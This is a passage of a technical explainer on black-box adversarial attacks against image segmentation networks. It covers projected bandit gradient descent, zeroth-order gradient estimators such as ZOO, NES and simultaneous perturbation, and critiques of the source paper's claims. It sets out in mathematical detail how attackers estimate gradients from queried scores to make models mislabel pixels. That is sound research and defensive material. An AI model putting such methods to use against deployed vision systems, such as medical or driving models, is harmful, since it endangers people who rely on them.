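# Black-box attacks on image segmentation models with bandit feedback and projected bandit gradient descent

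## Segmentation models and the attacker who can only ask

Image segmentation is the computer-vision task of labelling every pixel of an image, for example as "car", "road" or "sky". Its uses include tumour detection and autonomous driving. Like other image models, segmentation networks are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. These changes are often too faint for a person to notice, but they can make a network mislabel a large part of the image. An attacker who knows the network's internals can compute such a change directly. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs for the images they submit, and must use those outputs to work out how to change the image. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) proposes one method for doing this, called projected bandit gradient descent (PBGD).

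### What the model returns, and how to score it

A segmentation model takes in an image and returns a table with one row per pixel. Each row holds a probability, also called a confidence score, for every label in the model's vocabulary, and the probabilities in a row add up to 1. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, so a row with 0.6 for road and 0.4 for car gives "road". The vocabularies are small. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars, has 19 labels. Pascal VOC, a collection of internet photographs, has 21, and ADE20K, which covers 365 kinds of scene, has 150.

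Two measures of quality recur in this field. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) works label by label. For "car", it takes the pixels that truly show a car and the pixels that the model labelled "car", and divides the number in both groups by the number in at least one of them. It then averages the results over the labels. Take an image of four pixels, the first three road and the last one car:

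| Model's labels | Pixel accuracy | IoU, road | IoU, car | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road, road, road, car | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| car, road, road, car | 75% | 2/3 | 1/2 | 58% |
| road, road, road, road | 75% | 3/4 | 0 | 37.5% |

The last two rows each contain one wrong pixel, but the mistake that erases the only car lowers mIoU far more. This is why Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, warn that pixel accuracy favours the classes that fill most of the picture. An attack could remove every pedestrian from a street scene and barely change pixel accuracy. For both measures, a lower score after the attack means a stronger attack.

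Most benchmarks compute mIoU by pooling the pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. The alternative is to score each image separately and then average, a method the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) traces to Csurka and colleagues in 2013. Qu and colleagues average over images and labels. Wang and colleagues benchmarked 15 networks and found that image-level scores averaged by class are typically no higher than the pooled ones, so mIoU figures from papers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

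### The perturbation and its budget

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. This is a list of changes, one for each value the attacker can alter, and its length is the dimension N. Qu and colleagues count pixels, but a colour image has three values per pixel. They reduce Cityscapes images to 1024 by 512 pixels, so each image has 524,288 pixels and about 1.57 million values.

The budget ε limits the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the three norms are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04.

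The choice of norm affects how much an attacker can change an image. In their black-box tests, Qu and colleagues set a default budget of 10 in the l2 norm and 0.05 in the l-infinity norm. Spread evenly over 1.57 million values, an l2 budget of 10 changes each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, though the attacker may also concentrate the change on a few pixels. The l-infinity budget allows every value to change by nearly 13 steps at the same time.

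### From counting errors to climbing a loss

The attacker wants the model to mislabel as many pixels as possible within the budget. The number of mislabeled pixels is a poor guide because it changes only when some pixel's top label changes. A slight change to the image almost always leaves the count the same, so the attacker can't tell from the count whether the change helped.

Qu and colleagues therefore maximise a smoother quantity, the attack loss L(δ), as most attacks on image models do. In the simplest case, this is the cross-entropy summed over all pixels, where one pixel's cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives its true label. If a perturbation lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.55, the predicted label stays correct and the error count doesn't change, but the pixel's loss rises from 0.51 to 0.60, so the attacker has a signal to follow.

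The loss and the number of errors usually rise together, but an attack that maximizes the loss instead of the number of errors can use up its budget on pixels that are already mislabelled. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 at such a pixel adds 2.3 to the loss but creates no new error. With two labels, lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 at another pixel adds only 0.2 to the loss but flips the label.

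Computing the loss also requires a reference labelling. Qu and colleagues use the true labels. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) instead uses the model's own prediction for the unaltered image, which an attacker can get with one query (a single submission of an image to the model).

With a loss in hand, an attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute its gradient, written ∇L(δ). This is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each value in δ, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

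δ ← Proj(δ + α · ∇L(δ))

The attacker moves uphill by a distance set by the step size α. The projection, Proj, then replaces the result with the nearest perturbation within the budget. For the l-infinity norm, this means clipping every change to the range from −ε to ε. For the l2 norm, it means scaling the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer. (The method is called "descent", although the attacker climbs, because optimisers minimise by convention.) Many versions use only the sign of each slope, or rescale the gradient to a fixed length.

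How high such climbing gets depends on the shape of the loss. A function is Lipschitz if its steepness is limited, meaning there is a constant C such that moving the input a distance d never changes the value by more than C times d. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A concave function is the reverse, shaped like a dome. A climber who can find no upward step nearby has reached the maximum if the function is concave, but may be stuck at a lower point if it is convex. For example, on the curve x² between −1 and 2, a climber who starts at −0.5 and walks uphill stops at −1, where the height is 1, and never reaches the height of 4 at the other end.

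### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts these attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can run PGD directly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, which is either its confidence scores (score-based access) or just the final labels (label-only access, which much of the literature calls decision-based). An attacker can also get around this limited access with a transfer attack, which means training or borrowing a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and hoping the resulting image also fools the target.

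In practice, some attacks don't fit neatly into these categories. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, add an intermediate case in which the model returns scores only for its few most probable labels. They also include hybrid attacks that combine a substitute model with queries. Cai and colleagues built a hybrid for segmentation that crafts the image on a group of substitute models and uses at most 20 queries to the target to adjust each substitute's weight. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, still divides attacks into transfer-based and query-based, and divides query-based attacks into score-based and decision-based. It judges score-based attacks to be generally stronger than decision-based ones.

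PBGD is a score-based attack because the attacker needs the model's probability for each pixel's true label to compute the loss. Not every attacker has access to these probabilities. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* assumes an attacker who can submit any image but sees only the predicted outline of the nodule, as a user of a cloud diagnostic service might. Such an attacker cannot compute the cross-entropy loss.

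An attacker with label-only access still learns more from a segmentation model than from a classifier. A segmentation model returns a label for every pixel, so the attacker can see how much of the output has changed, not just whether a single label has. The attack in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) computes the image's mIoU from the returned labels and uses it as a guide.

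### Bandit feedback

A gambler in front of a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", learns what the chosen machine pays and nothing about the others. Mathematicians use the name bandit feedback for any problem of this kind, in which the learner sees the value of a function at the point tried but never its formula or its gradient. Qu and colleagues describe the black-box attack in these terms, over T rounds:

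- Action: the attacker picks a perturbation δ within the budget.
- Feedback: the attacker queries the model with the altered image and computes the loss L(δ) from the answer.
- Goal: the attacker tries to keep the regret small, meaning the total shortfall against the best fixed perturbation in hindsight.

General bandit theory allows the reward to change from round to round, but a trained segmentation model stays the same, so the attacker faces one fixed loss. However, there are infinitely many perturbations, so the attacker cannot try them all and must infer from a few loss values which direction increases the loss.

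PBGD queries the model at two nearby points on opposite sides of the current perturbation and uses the difference in loss to form a random estimate of the gradient. This estimate replaces ∇L(δ) in the PGD step.

Such an estimate is unbiased if its average over all the random draws equals the true value. A single draw can still be far off. If a slope is 3 and an estimator returns 10 or −4 with equal probability, the estimator is unbiased, but its estimate has the wrong sign half the time.

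### One perturbation for many pixels

An attack on a segmentation model has to change hundreds of thousands of decisions with a single δ, while an attack on a classifier has to change only one. A change that pushes one pixel towards a wrong label may push its neighbour back towards the right one. Chen and colleagues describe this as optimisation under many constraints at once, compared with one for classification. During attacks, they also observed that pixels that were wrong after one update returned to their correct labels after the next.

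In exchange, the attacker gets a lot of information. For a Cityscapes image at the reduced size, each query returns 19 probabilities for each of 524,288 pixels, about ten million numbers. A classifier with the same 19 classes would return only 19. This is Qu and colleagues' main argument for designing attacks specifically for segmentation. But plain PBGD sums the pixel losses and keeps only the total, so it reduces the roughly twenty million probabilities from each round's two queries to two numbers, and then to their difference. The total reflects small gains anywhere in the image, but not where they occurred. A second version of the attack, CR-PBGD, recovers a little of this information by giving more weight to pixels that seem easier to flip.

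### Where PBGD comes from

The immediate forerunner, *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, CVPR 2022), describes an attack on networks that label the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, partly from the links between them. The attacker adds or removes a limited number of links around one node, queries the model once per round for its scores, and estimates a gradient from the single resulting loss value. Because a link is either present or absent, the method searches over fractional values for the links and rounds them before each query.

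Binghui Wang and Youqi Li co-wrote both papers. The 2023 work keeps the bandit formulation and the projected step. Because pixel values can vary continuously, it needs no rounding, and a second query per round makes the gradient estimate much steadier.

Qu and colleagues present their method as the first black-box attack on image segmentation models "via bandit". The claim depends on that qualifier, because other black-box attacks on segmentation models came earlier. Qu and colleagues themselves report that Xie and colleagues tested in 2017 whether perturbations transfer from one segmentation model to another, and that pixel accuracy dropped by only 3 to 5%.

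Query-based black-box attacks on segmentation models also predate PBGD by three years. In *On the Matrix-Free Generation of Adversarial Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks*, Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues (2020) queried a network trained to pick out cars in street scenes and read its unrounded scores. Like PBGD, their method compares the network's outputs at two opposite points, but it keeps the whole map of differences and uses repeated comparisons to find the input pattern that the network amplifies most. The attack took 39 queries per image on average. They measured overlap with the true car regions by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. It averaged about 0.25 under the attack, against 0.83 under random noise of the same magnitude. The test covered one object class and one family of networks, and the method came with no bound on regret.

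In March 2023, Cai and colleagues made a competing claim to the first "targeted and query-based attacks for semantic segmentation", where "targeted" means that the attacker chooses which wrong labels the model outputs. Their attack relies on substitute models, which PBGD does not use. None of these three works treats the attack as a bandit problem, so Qu and colleagues' claim holds in the narrow form they give it.

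## Building a gradient from loss values

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient for a PGD step by querying the model at points a short distance γ from the current perturbation δ and comparing the losses there. The known estimators differ mainly in which points the attacker queries and how many.

### One value at a time

The most direct method raises a single value of the image by γ, lowers it by γ, and compares the two losses. For value number i, the estimated slope is

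ĝᵢ = (L(δ + γeᵢ) − L(δ − γeᵢ)) / 2γ

where eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this formula to attack image classifiers, with γ set to 0.0001. (ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation from function values alone.) The estimate is accurate. Its error shrinks with the square of γ, until rounding in the model's scores takes over.

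The weakness of this method is that it needs two queries per value, or 2N for the whole gradient. Inception-v3, the network that Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each image has 268,203 values, so one gradient needs 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, that takes an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. A Cityscapes image at the reduced size would need 3.1 million queries per gradient. By comparison, Qu and colleagues run PBGD for 15,000 rounds by default, for a total of 30,000 queries in the entire attack.

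ZOO estimates only part of the gradient in each round. Chen, Zhang and colleagues pick 128 values at random, use 256 queries to estimate their slopes, update only those values and then pick again. Qu and colleagues list ZOO at two queries per pixel per round, which is right for a full gradient but not for the attack as Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran it. The drawback of updating in batches is that an attacker needs 12,288 batches of 128 values to change every value of a Cityscapes image once.

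Qu and colleagues' second objection is that the formula assumes the loss has a slope everywhere. Some losses have kinks, where no slope exists. Averaging the loss over a small neighbourhood removes the kinks and leads to estimators that need only one or two queries for all N values.

### Smoothing the loss

The smoothed loss at δ is the average of L over a ball of radius γ around δ:

L̂(δ) = E[L(δ + γv)]

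Here v is a random point in the unit ball (the points at l2 distance 1 or less from the origin), and E is the average over all such points.

For example, the function L(x) = |x| has a kink at 0. Its average L̂(x) over the interval from x − γ to x + γ is (x² + γ²)/(2γ) when x is within γ of 0, and |x| further out. Averaging rounds the bottom of the V, where the slope is now x/γ and rises steadily from −1 to 1. It also raises the value at 0 from 0 to γ/2. The estimators below approximate the gradient of L̂, so their usefulness depends on how close L̂ is to L.

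Smoothing gives a slope even to the count of mislabelled pixels, which is flat almost everywhere. As δ approaches a boundary where a pixel becomes mislabelled, more of the ball around δ lies beyond that boundary, so the average count over the ball rises gradually.

### From the ball to its surface

Computing L̂ exactly would take infinitely many queries, but its gradient depends only on the loss at the surface of the ball. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) gives the following proof.

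Write the average as an integral over the ball, divided by the ball's volume. Now slide the ball a tiny distance to the right. It still covers nearly all the points it covered before. It gains a thin crescent on the right and loses one on the left, so the integral changes only through the values of L on the surface. Points at the front count positively, points at the back count negatively, and points at the top and bottom hardly count, because the surface there slides along itself. The divergence theorem puts this in a formula:

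∇ ∫ L(δ + w) dw over the ball = ∫ L(δ + w) · (w/‖w‖) dS over the sphere

Both the ball and the sphere have radius γ, and w/‖w‖ is the outward direction at the surface point w. With a single variable, the ball is an interval, and the theorem reduces to the familiar fact that the derivative of the integral of L from x − γ to x + γ is L(x + γ) − L(x − γ).

The next step turns the surface integral into an average. An integral over the sphere equals the sphere's area times the average over it, and the left side still needs dividing by the ball's volume. The ratio of area to volume is N/γ. For a circle, it is 2πγ/πγ² = 2/γ, and for an ordinary sphere it is 3/γ. The result is

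∇L̂(δ) = (N/γ) · E[L(δ + γu) u]

where u is a random direction of length 1, with all directions equally likely.

The one-point estimator simply leaves out the averaging. The attacker draws one u, makes one query and uses

(N/γ) · L(δ + γu) · u

as the gradient. No estimator could cost less, and its average over all directions is exactly ∇L̂. But a single draw says very little. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the estimate always points along u, even when u leads downhill. The slope shows up only in the length of the estimate, which is a little greater for uphill directions than for downhill ones. The attacker has to average a great many draws before this difference outweighs the randomness of u.

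A second query fixes the sign. The direction −u is exactly as likely as u, so the identity stays true with −u in its place:

∇L̂(δ) = (N/γ) · E[L(δ − γu) · (−u)]

Adding the two versions and halving gives

∇L̂(δ) = E[(N/2γ) · (L(δ + γu) − L(δ − γu)) · u]

The expression inside the average is the two-point estimator, which PBGD uses. It takes two queries regardless of image size. Apart from the factor N, it is the slope of the loss along u multiplied by u. If the loss falls along u, the difference is negative and the estimate points along −u, so with a small enough γ it never points in a direction that lowers the loss.

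The factor N compensates for measuring the loss along only one direction, u. The squared components of u add up to 1, so each averages 1/N, and without the factor the estimates would average to one Nth of the gradient. If an attacker sets N to the number of pixels but varies three colour values in each, the estimates will be a third of the correct length, which a larger step size can correct.

The derivation uses the fact that on an l2 sphere the outward direction at u is u itself. Qu and colleagues write the same formula for every lp norm, although this need not hold when p is not 2.

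The attacker still learns the slope in only one direction and nothing about the slopes perpendicular to it, so a single gradient estimate is mostly due to chance.

### An example with two values

Suppose the perturbation has two values and the loss is L = δ₁² + 3δ₂. At δ = (1, 0), the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 3). Smoothing only adds a constant to this loss, so L̂ has the same gradient. With γ = 0.1 and u = (0.6, 0.8), the two query points are (1.06, 0.08) and (0.94, −0.08), and their losses are 1.3636 and 0.6436. The two-point estimator multiplies the difference, 0.72, by N/2γ = 10 to get 7.2, and then by u to get (4.32, 5.76). The one-point estimator multiplies only the first loss by N/γ = 20, which gives 27.272 times u.

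The table adds a second direction at right angles to the first:

| Direction u | L(δ + γu) | L(δ − γu) | Two-point estimate | One-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.3636 | 0.6436 | (4.32, 5.76) | (16.4, 21.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.9864 | 1.0264 | (−0.32, 0.24) | (15.8, −11.8) |
| Average | | | (2, 3) | (16.1, 5.0) |

Neither two-point estimate is close to the gradient, but their average equals it exactly. Because the loss is quadratic, the difference in loss between opposite points gives the exact slope along u. This slope is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 along (0.6, 0.8) and −0.2 along (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the slope by u gives the part of the gradient that lies along u. The two directions are perpendicular, so these parts add up to the whole gradient. Each two-point estimate is twice the corresponding part because N = 2, so averaging the estimates gives the sum of the parts.

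The same argument works for N values and N perpendicular directions, and requires 2N queries. ZOO's formula is the special case in which the directions are the coordinate axes. In this example, querying along the axes also takes four queries and gives slopes of 2 and 3. Rotating the axes doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for the complete gradient. With random directions, the attacker can stop after one pair of queries and still take a step that changes every value, but the estimate of the gradient's direction is much rougher.

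The example also shows why the one-point estimates are so long. The loss of 1.3636 is the sum of 1, the loss at δ; 0.36, from the slope; and 0.0036, from the curvature. Multiplied by 20, these become 20, 7.2 and 0.072. Only the 7.2 depends on the gradient. At the opposite point, only the slope's part changes sign, so taking the difference between the losses cancels the other parts.

Shrinking γ makes the one-point estimator worse. With γ = 0.01, its estimate along (0.6, 0.8) grows to about (124, 166), while the two-point estimate is still (4.32, 5.76).

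A version between the one-point and two-point forms compares L(δ + γu) with L(δ). It removes the 20 but keeps the curvature's 0.072, so here it gives 7.272 times u. The attacker queries the loss at δ once and reuses it for every direction, so K directions need K + 1 queries instead of 2K. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list this version beside the other two, all three with the same average.

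### Simultaneous perturbation

These estimators are much older than attacks on neural networks. They come from stochastic approximation, the study of how to optimise a quantity from noisy measurements. The classical method, by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, measures two points per coordinate, as ZOO's formula does. Koronacki later proposed a version with random unit vectors.

The best-known form is simultaneous perturbation, which Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, developed from work he had begun in 1987. The experimenter changes all values at once by a random vector Δ, measures the loss on both sides and estimates every slope from the same difference:

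ĝᵢ = (L(δ + γΔ) − L(δ − γΔ)) / (2γΔᵢ)

The entries of Δ are independent. Each is typically +1 or −1 at random (Cao, 2014, *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*). Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so in this case Spall's formula is also a slope multiplied by a direction. It has no explicit factor of N because a vector of N entries of ±1 has length √N, and multiplying by that vector twice, once to measure the slope and once to build the estimate, supplies the factor.

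In the two-value example, Δ = (1, 1) gives the estimate (5, 5), and Δ = (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). The average is again (2, 3). Each estimate for the first value is its true slope, 2, plus or minus the other value's slope, 3. In an image, every estimated slope includes the slopes of all the other values, each with a random sign. These extra terms cancel over many draws but can outweigh the true slope in any single one.

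Spall's main theoretical result was that the reduction in measurements per gradient often carries over to the whole optimisation. With p values to adjust, his method reaches a given accuracy in as many steps as coordinate differences, but each step needs only 1/p as many measurements. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes very long runs, and it applies to a setting where measurements are usually noisy. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, found that methods using random directions usually need at most n times more iterations than standard gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. If an attack came near that limit, the extra steps would cancel the reduction in measurements per step. A segmentation model normally returns the same scores each time for the same image, so the attacker's setting does not closely match Spall's.

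The estimator remains in use against segmentation models. In *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attacked models that learn a segmentation task from an example image and its coloured labelling. They cite Spall's 1992 paper for their estimator and average its estimates over 32 random ±1 directions per step. Each of the 600 steps uses 64 queries for the estimate and one to check progress. The total of 39,000 queries is not far from PBGD's default of 30,000, though they search a coarser grid of 12,288 values.

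### One measurement, then two again

Spall (1997), in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation*, asked whether the second measurement could also be dropped. The one-measurement form divides L(δ + γΔ) by γΔᵢ. Spall expanded the loss around δ and found the same unwanted parts as in the example above, one from the loss at δ and one from the curvature. These parts cancel exactly in every draw when there are two measurements, but only on average when there is one.

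Spall then tested both forms on a function of five variables whose lowest value was zero. In one setting, the one-measurement form reached about the same accuracy with 3,042 measurements as the two-measurement form did with 4,000. But it diverged from some starting points where the two-measurement form converged. Spall recommended two measurements for most problems. He thought a single measurement was useful mainly in control systems, where the process might change before the operator could take a second.

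An attack on a segmentation model is close to the worst case for the one-measurement estimate. The loss sums over hundreds of thousands of pixels, so it is usually large from the start, and it grows as the attack succeeds. The uninformative part of the estimate grows with the loss. The model also stays the same between queries, so the attacker has no reason to avoid a second query.

Flaxman and colleagues needed an estimate that uses a single evaluation, because in their setting the function changes every round and the learner can evaluate it only once. Their example is a company that divides its advertising among several channels each week and learns that week's total profit, but never what another division would have earned. They start from the difference L(δ + γu) − L(δ), multiplied by u. The second term, L(δ)u, averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely, so they can drop it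 without changing the average and evaluate only L(δ + γu).

They acknowledge that Granichin and Spall had independently proposed similar one-point estimates. The smoothing argument doesn't require the function to be differentiable, whereas Spall's analysis required it to have three derivatives. Smoothing over a ball was also an earlier idea, which lecture notes from the University of Waterloo trace to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin.

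Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao (2010), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback*, put the second evaluation back. They let the learner query each round's function at two points, and their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random unit vector u.
2. Observe the loss at the current point plus γu and minus γu.
3. Multiply the difference by N/2γ and by u.
4. Take a step along the result and project back onto the allowed set.

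Apart from notation, this update differs from PBGD's in two ways. Agarwal and colleagues step in the opposite direction, because they minimise the loss and the attacker maximises it. They also project onto a slightly smaller set, so that the next two query points stay within the allowed one. They use the symmetry between u and −u to justify the estimator, and they show that its length cannot exceed N times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, however small γ is.

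*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) credits Nesterov and, independently, Agarwal and colleagues with noticing how much a second evaluation helps. Nesterov drew his directions from a Gaussian distribution instead of a sphere, so the smoothed function in the 2017 journal version of his paper, written with Spokoiny, is an average over Gaussian noise instead of over a ball.

### Natural evolution strategies

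The Gaussian form came to image attacks through natural evolution strategies (NES), which try random variations of a candidate and move it towards those that score well. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES to attack an Inception-v3 classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

NES starts from the average loss over a cloud of Gaussian noise around the current image, E[L(δ + σw)]. The entries of w are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and σ sets the width of the cloud. Shifting the centre of the cloud makes points on one side more likely and points on the other side less likely, in proportion to how far out they lie. This leads to

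∇E[L(δ + σw)] = (1/σ) · E[L(δ + σw) w]

The formula is the one-point identity again, without any divergence theorem, because a Gaussian cloud has no surface.

Ilyas and colleagues don't use the one-point estimate by itself. They draw the noise in mirrored pairs, so that for every w they also query the model at −w. The two terms of a pair combine, and with n pairs the estimate becomes

(1/n) · Σ [(L(δ + σwⱼ) − L(δ − σwⱼ)) / 2σ] · wⱼ

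Each term of this sum is a two-point estimate with a Gaussian direction, and NES with mirrored samples averages n such estimates.

For images, it hardly matters whether the directions are Gaussian or drawn from a sphere. A Gaussian vector with N entries is equally likely to point in any direction, and its length is close to √N. For the 1.57 million values of a reduced Cityscapes image, the length is about 1,254 and typically varies by less than 1 from draw to draw. If w = √N u and σ = γ/√N, each term in the sum becomes (N/2γ)(L(δ + γu) − L(δ − γu))u, which is the estimator in PBGD.

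Ilyas and colleagues also point out that random Gaussian vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the attacker gets roughly the orthogonal pair of the example without having to construct it. But when the attacker draws far fewer directions than the image has values, the average can reflect only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.

Ilyas and colleagues fed the sign of the estimated gradient into PGD to make a classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Computing a single full gradient by coordinate differences on the same network would take 46 times as many queries.

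They also attacked the classifier with only its top label visible. Averaging over random noise turned the label into a gradual score, much as smoothing turns an error count into a slope. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

Qu and colleagues compare the methods by queries per round, reporting 2 for their own estimator and at least 100 for NES. The difference comes from how many pairs the attacker averages before moving. Fifty two-point estimates would also take 100 queries, and NES with one mirrored pair would take 2. The better choice depends on whether many rough steps gain more than a few careful ones, which queries per round don't measure.

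### What was new in 2023

Agarwal and colleagues published the two-point estimator 13 years before Qu and colleagues, who call it "novel" and present it as a combination of ZOO and the one-point estimator. Qu and colleagues derive it with the same symmetry argument, replacing u with −u and averaging, and prove the same limit on its length. The earlier paper also included the projected step. Qu and colleagues cite Flaxman and colleagues, Granichin, and Spall's 1997 paper, but neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Nesterov and Spokoiny. They may well have found the estimator independently. Ilyas and colleagues had also already used it in a projected attack on an image model in 2018, running PGD on averaged two-point estimates.

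Applying the two-point estimate to a segmentation model's loss, summed over all pixels, was new, as were the pixel weights of CR-PBGD.

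## What unbiased, stable and query-efficient mean

Qu and colleagues describe the two-point estimator as unbiased, stable and query-efficient, and compare it with four other methods. One of these, SimBA, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It tries one direction at a time and keeps the change if the loss improves. Their comparison includes these entries:

| Method | Queries per round | Stable | Unbiased |
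|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (coordinate differences) | 2 per pixel | yes | yes |
| NES | 100 or more | no | yes |
| SimBA | 1 per pixel | no | no |
| One-point | 1 | no | yes |
| Two-point | 2 | yes | yes |

On an image of ordinary size, a single two-point estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, although the table suggests that the two-point estimator matches ZOO with a tiny fraction of the queries. The table is consistent with this because "unbiased" describes the average of many estimates, "stable" only limits the length of one estimate, and the number of queries per round doesn't measure how much a round achieves.

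### Unbiased, but for the smoothed loss

The two-point estimate averages to ∇L̂, the gradient of the smoothed loss, but the attacker wants ∇L. The difference between the two gradients depends on the loss.

Qu and colleagues prove that if L is Lipschitz with constant C, the values of L̂ and L differ by at most Cγ, because no point in the ball is further than γ from its centre. The gradients can still differ greatly. In the earlier example L = |x|, the slope of L is 1 but the slope of L̂ is only 0.1 at x = γ/10. In the worst case, the gap between the gradients is close to 2C, which happens when the loss rises at rate C in a thin region around δ and falls at rate C everywhere else in the ball. Shrinking γ reduces the gap towards zero at any one point where L has a gradient, but no single γ is small enough for every Lipschitz loss.

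A loss is smooth if its gradient is also Lipschitz, meaning that moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most Hd for some constant H. The gradient of L̂ at δ is then the average of ∇L over the ball, and it differs from ∇L(δ) by at most Hγ. If the curvature also changes gradually, the differences on opposite sides of δ nearly cancel, and the gap shrinks with γ².

ZOO's "yes" under "unbiased" is a mistake if the target is ∇L. ZOO's coordinate differences involve no randomness, so their average is the estimate itself and any error is bias. For L = x³ at x = 1, the slope is 3 but the formula gives 3 + γ², which is 3.01 every time when γ = 0.1. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error for n values by √n·Mγ²/6 when the loss values are exact, where M limits how fast the curvature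 changes.

ZOO deserves its mark under one reading of "unbiased". Each coordinate difference is exactly the slope of L averaged over an interval of length 2γ along that coordinate, so ZOO is exact for a set of averaged losses, one per coordinate. Similarly, the two-point estimator is unbiased for a loss averaged over a ball. Neither is unbiased for L itself, except on special losses such as quadratics.

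Qu and colleagues also call unbiasedness a necessary condition for an estimate to be close to the true gradient. ZOO is a counterexample, since its estimate is biased but very close to the true gradient when γ is small. The two-point estimator is unbiased, but its estimates can be far from the true gradient.

### Spheres in other norms

Qu and colleagues draw u from the unit sphere of the lp norm that limits the perturbation, but the outward direction in the formula equals u only on the l2 sphere.

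We can calculate the size of the error for a linear loss, although this calculation is not in the paper. If the gradient is a, the slope along u is a·u, the sum of the products aᵢuᵢ, and the two-point estimate is N(a·u)u. Products of two different entries of u average to zero because their signs are independent. Entry i of the estimate therefore averages N·E[uᵢ²]·aᵢ, so the estimator is unbiased only if E[uᵢ²] = 1/N.

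On the l2 sphere, the squares add up to 1, so this holds. The l-infinity sphere is the surface of a cube. Each entry has a 1/N chance of being the one fixed at ±1, and is otherwise spread evenly between −1 and 1, where its square averages 1/3. The total is (N + 2)/3N. On the l1 sphere, E[uᵢ²] = 2/(N(N + 1)). Multiplying by N gives the factor by which the average estimate misses the gradient:

| Sphere | Factor | N = 2 | N = 524,288 |
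|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l-infinity | (N + 2)/3 | 4/3 | about 175,000 |
| l1 | 2/(N + 1) | 2/3 | about 0.000004 |

The case N = 2 is easy to check. The l-infinity sphere is the outline of a square. Half the time, a random point lies on a vertical side, where u₁² = 1. Otherwise it lies on a horizontal side, where u₁² averages 1/3. The average over all sides is 2/3, and doubling it gives 4/3. The l1 sphere is the outline of a diamond, on which |u₁| is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so u₁² averages 1/3, and doubling that gives 2/3.

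The average estimate still points along the gradient, so for a linear loss the error has the same effect as a badly chosen step size. But Qu and colleagues list a single step size, 0.0005, for their black-box tests in all three norms, and their convergence proof assumes that the estimator is unbiased.

Akhavan, Pontil and colleagues (2022), in *A gradient estimator via L1-randomization for online zero-order optimization*, give the correct form for the l1 sphere. The outward direction is the same everywhere on a flat face of the diamond, and it depends only on the signs of the entries of u. The estimate is

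(N/2γ) · (L(δ + γu) − L(δ − γu)) · sign(u)

where sign(u) replaces each entry with +1 or −1. They prove that its average is exactly the gradient of L smoothed over the l1 ball. For a linear loss, the factor becomes N·E[|uᵢ|], which is 1 because the absolute values add up to 1. The estimate is also cheap to store, at one bit per value plus a single number. *Gradient-free optimization of highly smooth functions* (2023) analyses the bias and variance of this estimator beside those of the l2 version.

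The same theorem gives a correct l-infinity form of the estimator. The outward direction on a face of the cube is the axis perpendicular to that face, so each estimate has only one nonzero entry, although the two query points differ in every value. An attacker can more simply draw u from the l2 sphere whatever norm the budget uses, because the projection depends on that norm but the estimator doesn't have to.

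### Stable means bounded

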